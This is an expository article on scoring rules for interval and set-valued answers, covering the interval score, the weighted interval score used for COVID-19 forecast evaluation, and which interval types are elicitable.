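# Scoring rules for interval and set-valued answers that penalize both overreach and vacuity

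## What makes an interval or set answer good, and why can a useless one always be correct?

A scoring rule is a formula that takes a reported answer and what an evaluator later observes or checks, and returns a reward or a loss. Weather services, economists and machine-learning researchers use scoring rules to rank forecasters and to give them a reason to report what they believe. Most of the theory deals with questions that have a single correct value, as Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues noted in *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* (2020).

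Evidence often supports only a range or a set of possibilities. An economist may be able to say only that next year's inflation will be between 2% and 4%, and a doctor may have narrowed a diagnosis to three diseases. An interval or set answer can fail in two opposite ways. It can overreach by being narrower than the evidence supports, with a single point as the extreme case. It can also be vacuous, meaning so wide that it is true whatever the facts are.

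### One trial, four answers

Suppose a trial randomly assigns patients to a drug or to no drug, and 70% recover with the drug and 40% without it. Suppose also that both percentages are exact, with no sampling error. What share of patients would recover only if they took the drug?

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study this share as the "probability of necessity and sufficiency"; *Personalized Decision Making* (2022) calls it P(benefit). Maringgele (2025), in *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*, describes four types of patient: those who recover either way, those who recover neither way, those who recover only with the drug, and those who recover only without it. A trial cannot sort people into these types, because each patient either takes the drug or goes without, and nobody sees the other outcome. The two percentages determine how many patients recover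 under each condition but not how many would recover under both, and enrolling more patients would not change that.

The percentages do limit the share to a range. By Tian and Pearl's formula, it is at least 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 and at most 0.6 (the proportion who fail to recover without the drug), and every value in between fits the trial equally well. These values make up the identified set, which is all the values of a quantity compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. Assuming that the drug never prevents a recovery would shrink the set to the single value 0.3, but the trial's percentages neither establish that assumption nor rule it out, so the example does not use it.

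Now compare four answers.

| Answer | Width | Contains all of 0.3 to 0.6? | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | Yes | Vacuous |
| 0.45 | 0 | No | Overreach |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.3 | Yes | Valid and sharp |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.6 | Yes | Valid, but too wide |

A reported interval is a valid bound if it contains the whole identified set. A valid bound is sharp if no narrower bound is valid. Tian and Pearl describe a sharp bound as one that cannot be improved without strengthening the assumptions.

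Nothing in the trial favors the point 0.45 over 0.31 or 0.58, though it lies in the middle of the range and may be right. A regulator who weighs the drug's side effects against a benefit to 45% of patients is relying on precision that the answerer made up. The interval 0.2 to 0.8 has a milder fault: it certainly contains the true share, but it includes the possibility that only one patient in five benefits, which the trial rules out.

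Definitions of "valid" vary. Maringgele counts a bound as valid if it contains the true value, which he can check because he simulates his data. By that standard, 0.4 to 0.5 would be valid if the true share happened to be 0.47, and the answerer would get credit for luck. Requiring the bound to contain the whole identified set prevents this.

### Paying for correctness, paying for precision

Suppose the evaluator gives a score of 1 to an answer that contains the truth and 0 to one that does not. Then the vacuous answer, 0 to 1, always scores 1. The interval 0.3 to 0.6 also scores 1 if the answerer has calculated correctly, but she gains nothing by doing the calculation. If she has any doubt about her arithmetic, the vacuous answer is strictly better.

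The same problem arises in forecasting, where intervals are often judged by coverage, the share of cases in which the reported interval contains the true value. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) point out in *QuantSightBench*, a test of numerical forecasting by language models, that a model which always predicts "minus infinity to plus infinity" achieves perfect coverage.

Requiring coverage of exactly 90%, so that excessive caution also counts against the forecaster, does not solve this problem. Given ten questions, a forecaster can answer nine with the whole number line and the tenth with an absurd point. Her coverage is then 90%, even though all ten answers are worthless.

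*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) simulates a less contrived case, in which each day's outcome scatters around a level that changes from day to day. One forecaster knows the current level and centers her forecast on it. Another ignores it and issues the same long-run distribution every day. Both are calibrated, meaning that outcomes fall below each forecast quantile as often as they should, so a 90% interval from either contains the outcome 90% of the time. The second forecaster's intervals are about 1.4 times as wide, yet the standard calibration histogram, drawn from 10,000 simulated days, looks essentially flat for both.

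Rewarding precision alone encourages answers that are too narrow. If the evaluator only deducts the width of the interval, the point answer 0.45 loses nothing and beats every interval in the table. So does 0.99, or any other point, because the score no longer depends on the facts of the trial. Similarly, rewarding only concentration would give the top score to a forecast distribution with all its probability on a single point, even though such a forecast is probably badly calibrated, as *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) notes.

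A useful score therefore has to penalize both misses and width, and the relative weight of the two penalties determines which method scores best. Maringgele, for example, compared methods for bounding the average effect of a treatment in 2,000 simulated datasets, each with a hidden factor that influenced both treatment and outcome. Bounds that assume nothing about the hidden factor took up 50% of the possible range and missed the true effect in 0.05% of the datasets. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals from a regression, which cannot adjust for the hidden factor, missed in 13.4% of the datasets and took up about 8% of the range in the datasets where they contained the true effect.

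One of Maringgele's summary measures averages the widths and treats each miss as if the method had returned the full range. Lower is better, and the regression scores about 20 while the cautious bounds score about 50, because the measure penalizes a wrong answer no more than a vacuous one. Maringgele advises caution with the measure for a different reason, which is that in practice one rarely knows whether a bound contains the truth.

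"Sharp" has two meanings in this area that are easy to confuse. Forecasters use "sharpness" for how concentrated a forecast is. Gneiting and colleagues define it as a property of the forecast alone and want to maximize it subject to calibration. In that sense, 0.45 is the sharpest answer in the table. In the literature on bounds, a sharp bound is a valid bound that nobody can narrow further, so the sharp answer is 0.3 to 0.6, and 0.45 is not a valid bound. "Narrow" is adequate for small width, which leaves "sharp" free for the second meaning.

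### When honesty pays

Even a score that penalizes both faults can give people an incentive to misreport. A scoring rule is proper if honest reporting gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if only honest reporting does. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give the standard definition, in which the forecaster maximizes a reward. Many other authors use an equivalent definition in which the forecaster minimizes a loss.

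The Brier score shows how propriety works for a single probability. Let *x* be 1 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who reports the probability *p* suffers the loss (*p* − *x*)². If she actually believes that the probability of rain is *q*, her expected loss is

*p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term on the right does not depend on her report, and the first is zero only when *p* = *q*, so the Brier score is strictly proper. If her belief is 0.6, she expects to lose 0.24 by reporting 0.6, 0.33 by reporting 0.9, and 0.40 by reporting 1.

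Mitchell and Ferro, in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, contrast this with the absolute error |*p* − *x*|, which looks just as sensible. Its expected loss is *p* + *q* − 2*pq*, so the same forecaster expects to lose 0.48 if she is honest and only 0.40 if she says rain is certain. She minimizes her expected loss by reporting 1 whenever her belief is above one half and 0 whenever it is below, so an evaluator who uses this formula unintentionally rewards overreach.

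### Four tasks that need four kinds of score

It is hard to apply one proper score to every interval and set because answers of the same form can express quite different claims. "0.3 to 0.6" might be a prediction of a number in tomorrow's newspaper, a statement about the chance of rain, or a bound on the share of patients a drug helps. The evaluator has something different to check the answer against in each case.

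| Report | Example | What the evaluator sees | Answer that cannot be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval for a number | The silver market's supply deficit in 2025 | The number | The whole number line |
| Set of options | The possible classes of an object in a photograph | The right option | Every option |
| Range of probabilities for one event | A 50–70% chance of rain tomorrow | Rain or no rain | 0 to 1 |
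| Bounds on a quantity that nobody observes | The share of patients who recover only with the drug | The data and the assumptions | 0 to 1 |

An interval for a number that is later observed is the easiest answer to judge, because the evaluator can check whether the interval contains the number and, if not, measure how far outside it falls. The interval score is the interval's width plus a penalty that grows with this distance. But a request for a "90% interval" can be ambiguous. If a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the intervals from 0 to 0.9 and from 0.05 to 0.95 both contain it with probability 90%. Fissler and colleagues therefore insist that the score must match the exact feature of the forecaster's belief that the evaluator wants, and they warn that methods built for single-valued answers do not in general work for set-valued ones.

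With a set of options, there is usually no distance to measure. A classifier, a program that assigns objects to classes, either includes the right class in its list or leaves it out. In *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification*, Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2019) name two aims, correctness (the true class is among the candidates) and precision (the candidates are not too many). Discounted accuracy is a simple score that serves both. In the form used in *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012), it gives 1/*m* to a list of *m* classes that contains the right one and 0 to any other list.

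Counting the options does not capture everything a user may care about. In *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026) find only two comparisons clear-cut: a list that contains the truth is better than one that does not, and when one correct list is contained in another, the smaller is better. Outside these cases, preferences may reasonably differ. For a photograph of a car, a user might prefer a list of three vehicles to the shorter list "car or animal", because the three vehicles have something in common.

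Coverage has no direct meaning for a range of probabilities for a single event, because the outcome never falls inside or outside the range. Rain tomorrow is compatible with a forecast of 50–70% and with one of 10–20%. The range can also mean two things. Mitchell and Ferro consider a forecaster who has an exact probability in mind but must choose from fixed brackets, as meteorological offices often require. Proper scores exist for that case, but the obvious candidate, the Brier score of the bracket's midpoint, is proper only when the brackets are equally wide. If the brackets are 0–10%, 10–50% and 50–100%, and a forecaster believes the probability is 15%, her belief is closer to 5%, the midpoint of the lowest bracket, than to 30%, the midpoint of the bracket that contains it. She therefore expects a better score if she reports a range she thinks is wrong.

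Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, consider the harder case in which the belief itself is imprecise and the forecaster can say only that the chance of rain is between 50% and 70%. Her expected score is then also a range. Under the Brier score, she expects to lose between 0.22 and 0.26 if she reports 60%, and between 0.21 and 0.29 if she reports 70%. The 70% report is better if the chance of rain is near the top of her range and worse if it is near the bottom, so she has no basis for preferring either report. Singh and colleagues regard this kind of indecision as a key factor behind several theorems showing that no strictly proper score of the usual kind exists for imprecise beliefs.

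The drug trial belongs to the fourth task. Nobody can observe the share of patients who recover only with the drug, so an evaluator has no outcome from which to compute coverage or the size of a miss. She can still check the answer against the evidence. The answer 0.45 fails because a population in which the share is 0.35 could have produced the same recovery rates of 70% and 40%. An answer to this task is correct if it contains every value that the evidence leaves open, and an evaluator who knows the formula for the identified set can verify that 0.3 to 0.6 is both valid and sharp. In harder problems she may have no such formula, and then she may be able to confirm that a bound holds but not whether a narrower one would also hold.

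## How does the interval score charge for both width and misses?

When the evaluator will eventually see the number in question, one formula can charge for both faults. It goes back to Winkler's *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Interval Estimation* (1972). Let *l* and *u* be the lower and upper ends of the reported interval, and *y* the number that the evaluator later observes. She also fixes α, the share of outcomes that the interval is allowed to miss, so α is 0.2 for an 80% interval. The interval score is

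(*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance from *y* to the interval).

The distance is *l* − *y* if the outcome falls below the interval, *y* − *u* if it falls above, and zero if it falls inside. The score is a loss, so lower is better.

The first term, the width, applies to every forecast. The second applies only when the outcome falls outside the interval, and it grows with the size of the miss. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, give the example of a 50% interval from 40 to 60 when the outcome is 30. The width adds 20 to the score. Since α is 0.5, each unit of the miss adds 4, and the outcome is 10 units below the interval, so the miss adds 40 for a total of 60. The penalty per unit rises with the confidence level, to 10 for an 80% interval, 20 for a 90% interval and 100 for a 98% interval.

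Under the interval score, a forecaster can't game her coverage by answering most questions with the whole number line, because each of those answers has an infinite loss.

### Why the best endpoints are quantiles

Suppose the forecaster's belief about *y* is a probability distribution, and she is considering raising the upper end of her interval, *u*, by a small amount *d*. The extra width adds *d* to her loss whatever the outcome. If the outcome is above *u*, the extension also reduces her penalty for missing by (2/α)*d*. (The reduction is smaller for outcomes between the old and new endpoints, but the difference is negligible for small *d*.) The expected reduction is therefore (2/α)*d* times the probability that the outcome exceeds *u*.

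The extension lowers her expected penalty as long as that probability is greater than α/2. When it is smaller, she does better to move the endpoint inward. Her best upper endpoint therefore has a probability of α/2 above it, so it is the 1 − α/2 quantile of her belief. By the same reasoning, her best lower endpoint is the α/2 quantile. For an 80% interval, the best endpoints are the 10% and 90% quantiles.

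The argument about *u* did not depend on *l* because the interval score is a sum of two separate losses, one for each endpoint. The usual loss for a quantile at level τ, the pinball loss, is τ per unit if the outcome is above the report and 1 − τ per unit if it is below. Adding the pinball losses for the two endpoints and multiplying by 2/α gives the interval score.

The formula resolves the ambiguity in a request for a "90% interval" by favoring the equal-tailed interval, which leaves the same probability on each side. For a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected loss is 0.95 for the interval from 0.05 to 0.95 and 1.00 for the interval from 0 to 0.9, because a one-sided interval risks larger misses. The vacuous interval from 0 to 1 also has a loss of 1.00, so the one-sided interval does no better.

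### What the two failures cost

Now take a forecaster whose belief is a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and who has to give an 80% interval. For an interval from −*z* to *z*, her expected loss is

2*z* + 20 [φ(*z*) − *z*(1 − Φ(*z*))],

where φ is the height of the bell curve at *z* and Φ is the probability of an outcome below *z*.

| Report | Width | Expected charge for misses | Expected loss |
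|---|---|---|---|
| The point 0 | 0 | 7.98 | 7.98 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 1 | 3.96 | 4.96 |
| −1 to 1 | 2 | 1.67 | 3.67 |
| −1.28 to 1.28 | 2.56 | 0.95 | 3.51 |
| −2 to 2 | 4 | 0.17 | 4.17 |
| −5 to 5 | 10 | 0.00 | 10.00 |

The honest report, ±1.28, has the lowest expected loss. The point answer, 0, has no width penalty, but its expected loss is more than twice that of the honest report, even though 0 is the best single guess. The interval ±5 will almost certainly contain the outcome, but its expected loss is nearly three times that of the honest report.

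Small departures from honesty, however, add little to the expected loss. The interval ±1 has 68% coverage instead of 80%, yet its expected loss is less than 5% above the minimum. If two forecasters with this belief reported ±1 and ±1.28 on a series of independent questions, the evaluator would need more than 200 questions before she could expect the difference in their average scores to reach twice its standard error. Gross overreach takes far fewer questions to detect.

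An honest forecaster's expected loss equals the average outcome in the top tenth of her distribution minus the average outcome in the bottom tenth, here 1.755 − (−1.755) = 3.51. If the standard deviation doubles, so does the loss. A forecaster of a volatile quantity will therefore score worse than an equally skilled forecaster of a stable one, so raw scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, where both forecasters answered the same questions, the one who ignored the current level would have an average interval score about 1.4 times as high as her rival's, in line with her wider intervals.

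### Is there another formula that would do?

Many other formulas have the same optimum. For a quantity that is always positive, an evaluator could take the logarithms of *l*, *u* and *y* and apply the interval score to those. Logarithms preserve order, so the forecaster's best report would still consist of the same two quantiles. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, describe the whole family. Its members have the form

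*w*₁ (1{*y* ≤ *l*} − α/2) (*g*₁(*l*) − *g*₁(*y*)) + *w*₂ (1{*y* ≤ *u*} − 1 + α/2) (*g*₂(*u*) − *g*₂(*y*)),

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false, *w*₁ and *w*₂ are positive weights, and *g*₁ and *g*₂ are increasing functions. The interval score is the member with both weights equal to 2/α and *g*(*x*) = *x*. Under some regularity conditions, essentially every strictly proper score for equal-tailed intervals belongs to this family.

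Three further requirements narrow the choice:

- *Translation invariance*: adding the same constant to *l*, *u* and *y* leaves the score unchanged. It then makes no difference whether a forecaster counts temperature from the freezing point of water or from absolute zero.
- *Homogeneity*: multiplying all three by a positive constant multiplies the score by that constant, so a switch from dollars to cents cannot change a ranking.
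- *Symmetry*: reversing the sign of all three, and so swapping the ends of the interval, leaves the score unchanged. A firm's forecasters get the same score whether they predict its profit or its loss.

Brehmer and Gneiting prove that symmetry and translation invariance together leave only the interval score, up to equivalence. Symmetry and homogeneity give the same result if the score is also differentiable in the endpoints, except possibly where they coincide. Equivalent scores can differ by a positive constant factor or an added term that depends only on the outcome, since neither affects which report is best.

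Translation invariance forces *g*₁ and *g*₂ to be straight lines. Suppose the outcome equals the upper endpoint, so *u* = *y*. Then the second half of the formula is zero, and the first half reduces to *w*₁(α/2)(*g*₁(*y*) − *g*₁(*l*)). If shifting *l* and *y* together never changes this amount, *g*₁ must rise equally over any two stretches of equal length, and an increasing function can do that only if it is a straight line. The same argument applies to *g*₂. The two lines could still have different slopes, so that a unit of error would be penalized more at one end of the interval than at the other, but symmetry rules this out.

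The theorem is a strong argument for the interval score for evaluators who want these properties, but not all will. Symmetry alone still allows a large class of scores. An evaluator who cares about percentage errors has good reason to prefer a logarithmic scale, and the choice of scale, like the choice of α, depends on how much different errors matter to her.

Scores in this family can elicit only the two quantiles, which matters when the outcome is a whole number. Brehmer and Gneiting consider a count that takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. With α = 0.2, the interval from 1 to 2 has a width of 1 and an expected penalty for misses of 2. The interval from 0 to 3 has a width of 3 and never misses. Both have an expected loss of 3, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer the informative answer to the vacuous one. The tie arises because the probability in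 each tail is exactly α/2, and slightly different probabilities would break it. When such a tie occurs, telling forecasters to report the shortest eligible interval does not help, because every proper score for equal-tailed intervals gives all eligible intervals the same expected score.

### Several intervals at once

A single interval gives only two points of a forecaster's probability distribution. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which began collecting predictions from research teams in April 2020, asked instead for a median and eleven central intervals, at levels from 10% to 98%. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the combined forecasts in its public communications.

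Earlier influenza forecasting contests had used the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. That requires a probability for every possible range of case counts. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain that COVID-19 counts varied too much between places and over time for organizers to fix sensible ranges in advance. They proposed the weighted interval score instead. For a median *m* and *K* intervals with levels α₁ to α_K, it is

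[½ |*y* − *m*| + Σ (α_k/2) × (interval score at level α_k)] / (*K* + ½).

The weight α_k/2 cancels the factor 2/α_k in the penalty for misses. Each interval's penalty is therefore α_k/2 per unit of width, plus 1 per unit of distance between the interval and the outcome if it misses. The width penalty is only 0.01 per unit for a 98% interval, which has to be wide, but 0.45 for a 10% interval. The score is proper with these or any other non-negative weights.

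Bracher and colleagues show that with many evenly spaced levels, the weighted interval score approximates the continuous ranked probability score, a standard score for complete distributions. If a team claims certainty by putting all its quantiles on one number, its score is its absolute error. The score has the same units as the data, so the evaluator can read a score of 30 as roughly an error of 30 deaths.

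The weighted interval score and the logarithmic score can rank two forecasts differently when both miss badly. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. The first has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 31, and the second has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27. The first does better on the logarithmic score because its greater spread makes 190 slightly less improbable. The second does better on the weighted interval score (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better) because its quantiles are closer to 190. If the count were hospital beds, a planner who prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds with the second forecast and 118 with the first. That supports using the weighted interval score for planning, but Bracher and colleagues concede that the harsher logarithmic score may be more appropriate where a single misguided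 forecast would do great harm.

### Judging and weighting epidemic models

Cramer and colleagues used the weighted interval score to compare 28 models that predicted weekly COVID-19 deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. Because the teams had not all forecast the same weeks and places, the comparison took each pair of models, computed the ratio of their average scores on the forecasts they had in common, and combined these ratios into a relative score. A relative score of 1 matches a baseline that projects last week's deaths forward, and lower is better. Some of the results show how much coverage can hide:

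| Model | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage of 50% intervals | Relative error of point forecasts | Relative weighted interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88% | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hub ensemble | 90% | 53% | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Karlen-pypm | 86% | 47% | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 87% | 46% | 2.74 | 3.17 |
| Covid19Sim-Simulator | 34% | 11% | 0.85 | 1.02 |

Karlen-pypm and epiforecasts-ensemble1 had almost identical coverage, but epiforecasts-ensemble1's relative score was about five times as high. Covid19Sim-Simulator's point forecasts were 15% more accurate than the baseline's, but its intervals were too narrow. Its 95% intervals missed two times in three, and the penalties for those misses cancelled the advantage in accuracy.

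The Hub's ensemble had the best score. It combined all eligible submissions with equal weight, at first by taking the mean of each quantile across models and, from late July 2020, by taking the median. An obvious next step was to give more weight to models with better scores, and *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* reports that the Hub began producing a weighted ensemble alongside the unweighted one in February 2021.

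*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the Hub's method. A model with relative score *r* receives a weight proportional to exp(−θ*r*), up to 0.3. All models count equally when θ is 0, but when θ is 2, a model with a relative score of 0.8 gets about 2.2 times the weight of one with a relative score of 1.2. The method uses the θ that would have given the ensemble the best weighted interval score over the preceding weeks.

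Past scores did not reliably predict future ones. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) found in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* that weighting models can help when some have a stable record of good performance. The Hub adopted weighting for forecasts of deaths in November 2021. But some models went from among the best to among the worst within a few weeks, and Ray and colleagues recommend the unweighted median when performance is that unstable.

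Frutos and colleagues found similarly mixed results for influenza hospital admissions over three seasons. At least one weighted ensemble beat the unweighted median each season, but it was not always the same one. A weighted median based on the previous six weeks improved the national score by 3% in 2022–23 and 9% in 2023–24, then made it 8% worse in 2024–25. The CDC's operational influenza ensemble was still the unweighted median. These results don't count against the weighted interval score as a measure of past accuracy. The score has since become the "de facto standard" in epidemic forecasting, according to *EpiFlow* (2026).

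### What the interval score takes for granted

The argument about moving an endpoint used the probability of an outcome beyond it, so it assumed that the forecaster has a single probability distribution. Suppose instead that she can say only that the probability of an outcome above *u* is between 5% and 20%. With α = 0.2, extending the interval upward by one small unit increases the width penalty by 1 unit and reduces the expected penalty for misses by between 0.5 and 2 units, so she has no basis for deciding whether to extend it. The weighted interval score does not help, because it requires more quantiles of a distribution she does not have.

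The evaluator also needs an outcome to score against, and even an official count may not be final. States sometimes revised their COVID-19 death counts long afterward, and Ray and colleagues warn that models' relative performance can change dramatically depending on whether the original or revised figures are used. Cramer and colleagues used the data available on November 16, 2021, and left out 11 cases in which corrections had produced a negative number of weekly deaths.

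In the drug trial, no later count will supply *y*. Even if one did, the interval score would reward the wrong answer. Someone who considered every value from 0.3 to 0.6 equally likely would get the best expected score at α = 0.2 by reporting 0.33 to 0.57, the 10% and 90% quantiles of her belief. That is a correct 80% interval for her belief, but it isn't a valid bound because it leaves out values she considers possible.

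## Which kinds of interval can a score reward, and which plausible formulas fail?

The interval score rewards a forecaster for reporting her equal-tailed interval. An evaluator who wants a different interval, such as the shortest one that contains the outcome with 90% probability, needs to know whether any score would reward it. A feature of a belief is elicitable if, under some scoring rule, the correct report alone has the best expected score.

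Suppose a forecaster must predict how many days a repair will take. She believes the time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 days, so the probability density is highest at zero and falls from there. The evaluator could ask her for any of four intervals.

| Request | Honest answer | Elicitable? |
|---|---|---|
| The equal-tailed 90% interval | 0.5 to 30.0 days | Yes |
| The likeliest interval of 10 days | 0 to 10 days | Yes |
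| The shortest 90% interval | 0 to 23.0 days | Not for practically relevant classes of belief |
| Any 90% interval | 0.2 to 25.2 days, among many others | No |

The equal-tailed interval has to leave 5% of the probability on each side, so it excludes the first half-day, which is the most likely one. The shortest interval includes that half-day and is 6.4 days narrower, which makes it attractive to ask for.

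Brehmer and Gneiting worked out which of these kinds of interval a score can reward. The equal-tailed interval is elicitable because the interval score rewards it. The interval between any other two fixed quantiles, such as the 2% and 92% quantiles, is also elicitable.

Brehmer and Gneiting call the most likely interval of a fixed length the modal interval. A score of 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss is enough to elicit it. The forecaster cannot give a vacuously wide answer, because the evaluator fixes the width, so she does best to place the interval where it contains the most probability. The evaluator learns where her belief is concentrated but not how spread out it is. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that any other score that elicits the modal interval is equivalent to this one, whereas a whole family of scores elicits equal-tailed intervals.

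### The mixture test

One way to show that no score can elicit a feature is to consider a forecaster who thinks two models are equally likely to be right. Her belief is an equal mixture of the two, so her expected score for any report is the average of its expected scores under each model. If one report is best under both models, it is therefore also best under the mixture, and any report that scores worse than it under either model also scores worse under the mixture.

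If two beliefs have some correct reports in common, the correct reports for any mixture of them must be exactly the ones they share. Every elicitable feature has to pass this test, called the convex-level-sets test. The variance fails it because a belief that puts all its probability on 0 and a belief that puts all its probability on 10 both have a variance of 0, but their half-and-half mixture has a variance of 25.

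"Any 90% interval" fails too. Suppose the two models distribute their probability as follows:

| | Model A | Model B | Half-and-half mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome between 0 and 1 | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Outcome between 1 and 3 | 85% | 75% | 80% |
| Outcome between 3 and 4 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Coverage of the interval 0 to 3 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Coverage of the interval 1 to 4 | 95% | 85% | 90% |

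The interval from 0 to 3 is correct under both models, and the interval from 1 to 4 is correct under neither. A score that rewarded only correct answers would have to give 0 to 3 a better expected score under each model, and therefore under the mixture. But under the mixture, both intervals contain exactly 90% of the probability and should score equally well.

Asking for "at least 90%" doesn't help. The interval from 1 to 4 is then correct under model A but still wrong under model B, so it should score worse under the mixture, even though it is correct there.

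The shortest 90% interval fails the test when the outcome is a whole number. Suppose two models both assign probability 87% to a small clinic admitting 5 patients and 4% to it admitting 4. The first model assigns 4% to 6 patients, and the second assigns 2%. Under the first model, "4 to 5" and "5 to 6" each contain 91%, so both are shortest intervals. Under the second, "5 to 6" contains only 89%, so "4 to 5" is the only correct answer. In an equal mixture of the two models, "5 to 6" contains exactly 90% and is correct again, although by the test it should score worse than "4 to 5". Brehmer and Gneiting show that the problem persists even if the evaluator knows the most likely number and knows that the probabilities decrease on both sides of it.

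For continuous outcomes, the shortest interval passes the convex-level-sets test but can fail for another reason. In an example that Brehmer and Gneiting take from Frongillo and Kash, one model spreads 90% of its probability evenly between 0 and 1, and a second spreads 90% evenly between 0 and 2. Both spread the remaining 10% between 2 and 5. The shortest 90% intervals are 0 to 1 for the first model and 0 to 2 for the second.

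If the forecaster believes the first model but gives the second a one-in-a-million chance of being right, the interval from 0 to 1 contains slightly less than 90% of her probability, so the correct answer jumps to 0 to 2. But her expected scores change continuously with the weight she gives the second model. If 0 to 1 had a definite advantage when she was certain of the first model, a small enough weight on the second cannot remove it, and she still does better to report the wrong interval.

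Brehmer and Gneiting extend this result to much broader classes of belief, but they leave open whether a score exists when every value has some positive density, as in mixtures of normal distributions. The impossibility also depends on how varied the beliefs may be. If every forecaster's belief is symmetric with a single peak, the shortest interval is the equal-tailed one, and the interval score elicits it. If every belief has a density that declines from zero, as in the repair example, the shortest interval runs from zero to the 90% quantile, and the pinball loss is enough to elicit it. An evaluator who cannot assume either shape can ask for the full distribution, score it with a strictly proper rule, and calculate the shortest interval from it.

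People also often state an interval as a best guess plus or minus a margin. Fissler and colleagues studied 90% intervals centered on a feature of the belief, such as its mean or median. They prove that, under mild conditions, no twice continuously differentiable score can elicit such an interval, and they conjecture that these intervals are not elicitable in general. If the evaluator chooses the midpoint and asks only for the margin, a suitable score exists.

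### One correct answer or all of them

When a question has several correct answers, the evaluator can ask for one of them or for the full set. Fissler and colleagues call the first report selective and the second exhaustive, and prove that, under mild conditions, no set-valued feature is elicitable in both ways.

The median shows why. Suppose the outcome will be either 2 or 4, with equal probability. Every number from 2 to 4 is then a median with an expected absolute error of 1, and any number outside that range has a larger expected error. Absolute error therefore elicits any one of these medians. A score meant to elicit the whole range faces the same difficulty as one meant to elicit the shortest interval. If a millionth of the probability moves from 4 to 2, the only median is 2, so the correct exhaustive report shrinks at once from a range to a point while the expected scores barely change.

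The general proof uses the same argument. Suppose some score elicits single correct answers, and the correct answers under belief G are only some of those under belief F. By the convex-level-sets test, if the forecaster mixes even a little of G into F, only G's answers remain correct. The complete set therefore shrinks abruptly, and no score for complete sets can reward the correct report both under F and under mixtures close to F.

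The theorem requires that such a pair of beliefs exists and that expected scores are finite. If infinite penalties are allowed, an evaluator can elicit the narrowest interval that is certain to contain the outcome, for instance by setting the penalty to the interval's width when it contains the outcome and to infinity when it doesn't. Brehmer and Gneiting note that finite scores cannot elicit this interval.

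An evaluator can elicit the complete set of 90% intervals. Suppose a forecaster lists every interval that she thinks has at least a 90% chance of containing the outcome. For each interval listed, the evaluator charges her 0.9 and pays her 1 if the interval contains the outcome. An interval with probability *p* brings an expected gain of *p* − 0.9, so she should list those with at least 90% and leave out the rest. Fissler and colleagues' score adds up these gains over all possible intervals, with weights the evaluator chooses.

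Since this set is exhaustively elicitable, their theorem implies that no score can reward a forecaster for reporting just one interval of her choice from it. The exhaustive report is also far more demanding than an ordinary interval, because it is a curve that gives, for each lower endpoint, the smallest upper endpoint that brings coverage to 90%. For the set of all shortest intervals, Fissler and colleagues found classes of belief for which neither kind of report is elicitable.

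### A fixed price for width

An evaluator who starts from a formula instead of a target may elicit something she does not want. One natural formula subtracts a fixed amount per unit of width and adds a bonus for a hit. Cohen and Strawderman studied losses of this kind in 1973, according to Schafer and Stark. In *Evaluating Confidence Sets Using Loss Functions*, Casella and Hwang (1991) derived conditions under which combining size and coverage in one loss gives a solution equivalent to treating them as separate criteria.

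Suppose the penalty is 0.5 per unit of width and the bonus is 1. If the forecaster's belief is spread evenly over 1 unit, widening her interval by a small amount *d* adds 0.5*d* to her penalty and raises her chance of the bonus by *d*, so she should report the whole unit. If her belief is spread evenly over 4 units, the same widening still adds 0.5*d* to her penalty but raises her chance of the bonus by only 0.25*d*, so her best answer is a single point. The formula thus rewards the forecaster who knows less for extreme overreach.

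More generally, she should include the values at which her probability density is above 0.5 and leave out the others. For normal distributions, the results are:

| Standard deviation of the belief | Width of the best interval | Probability of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 90% |
| 0.4 | 0.94 | 76% |
| 0.7 | 0.72 | 39% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0% |

As her uncertainty grows, the interval first widens too slowly and then narrows until it disappears.

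Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993), in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation*, examined this behavior for Student's *t* interval, the usual confidence interval for an average, whose width is proportional to the sample's standard deviation. Cutting the interval to a single point whenever that standard deviation is large enough never raises the expected loss and sometimes lowers it, so the loss rewards claiming perfect precision when the data are noisiest. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) traces the paradox to the statistician James Berger.

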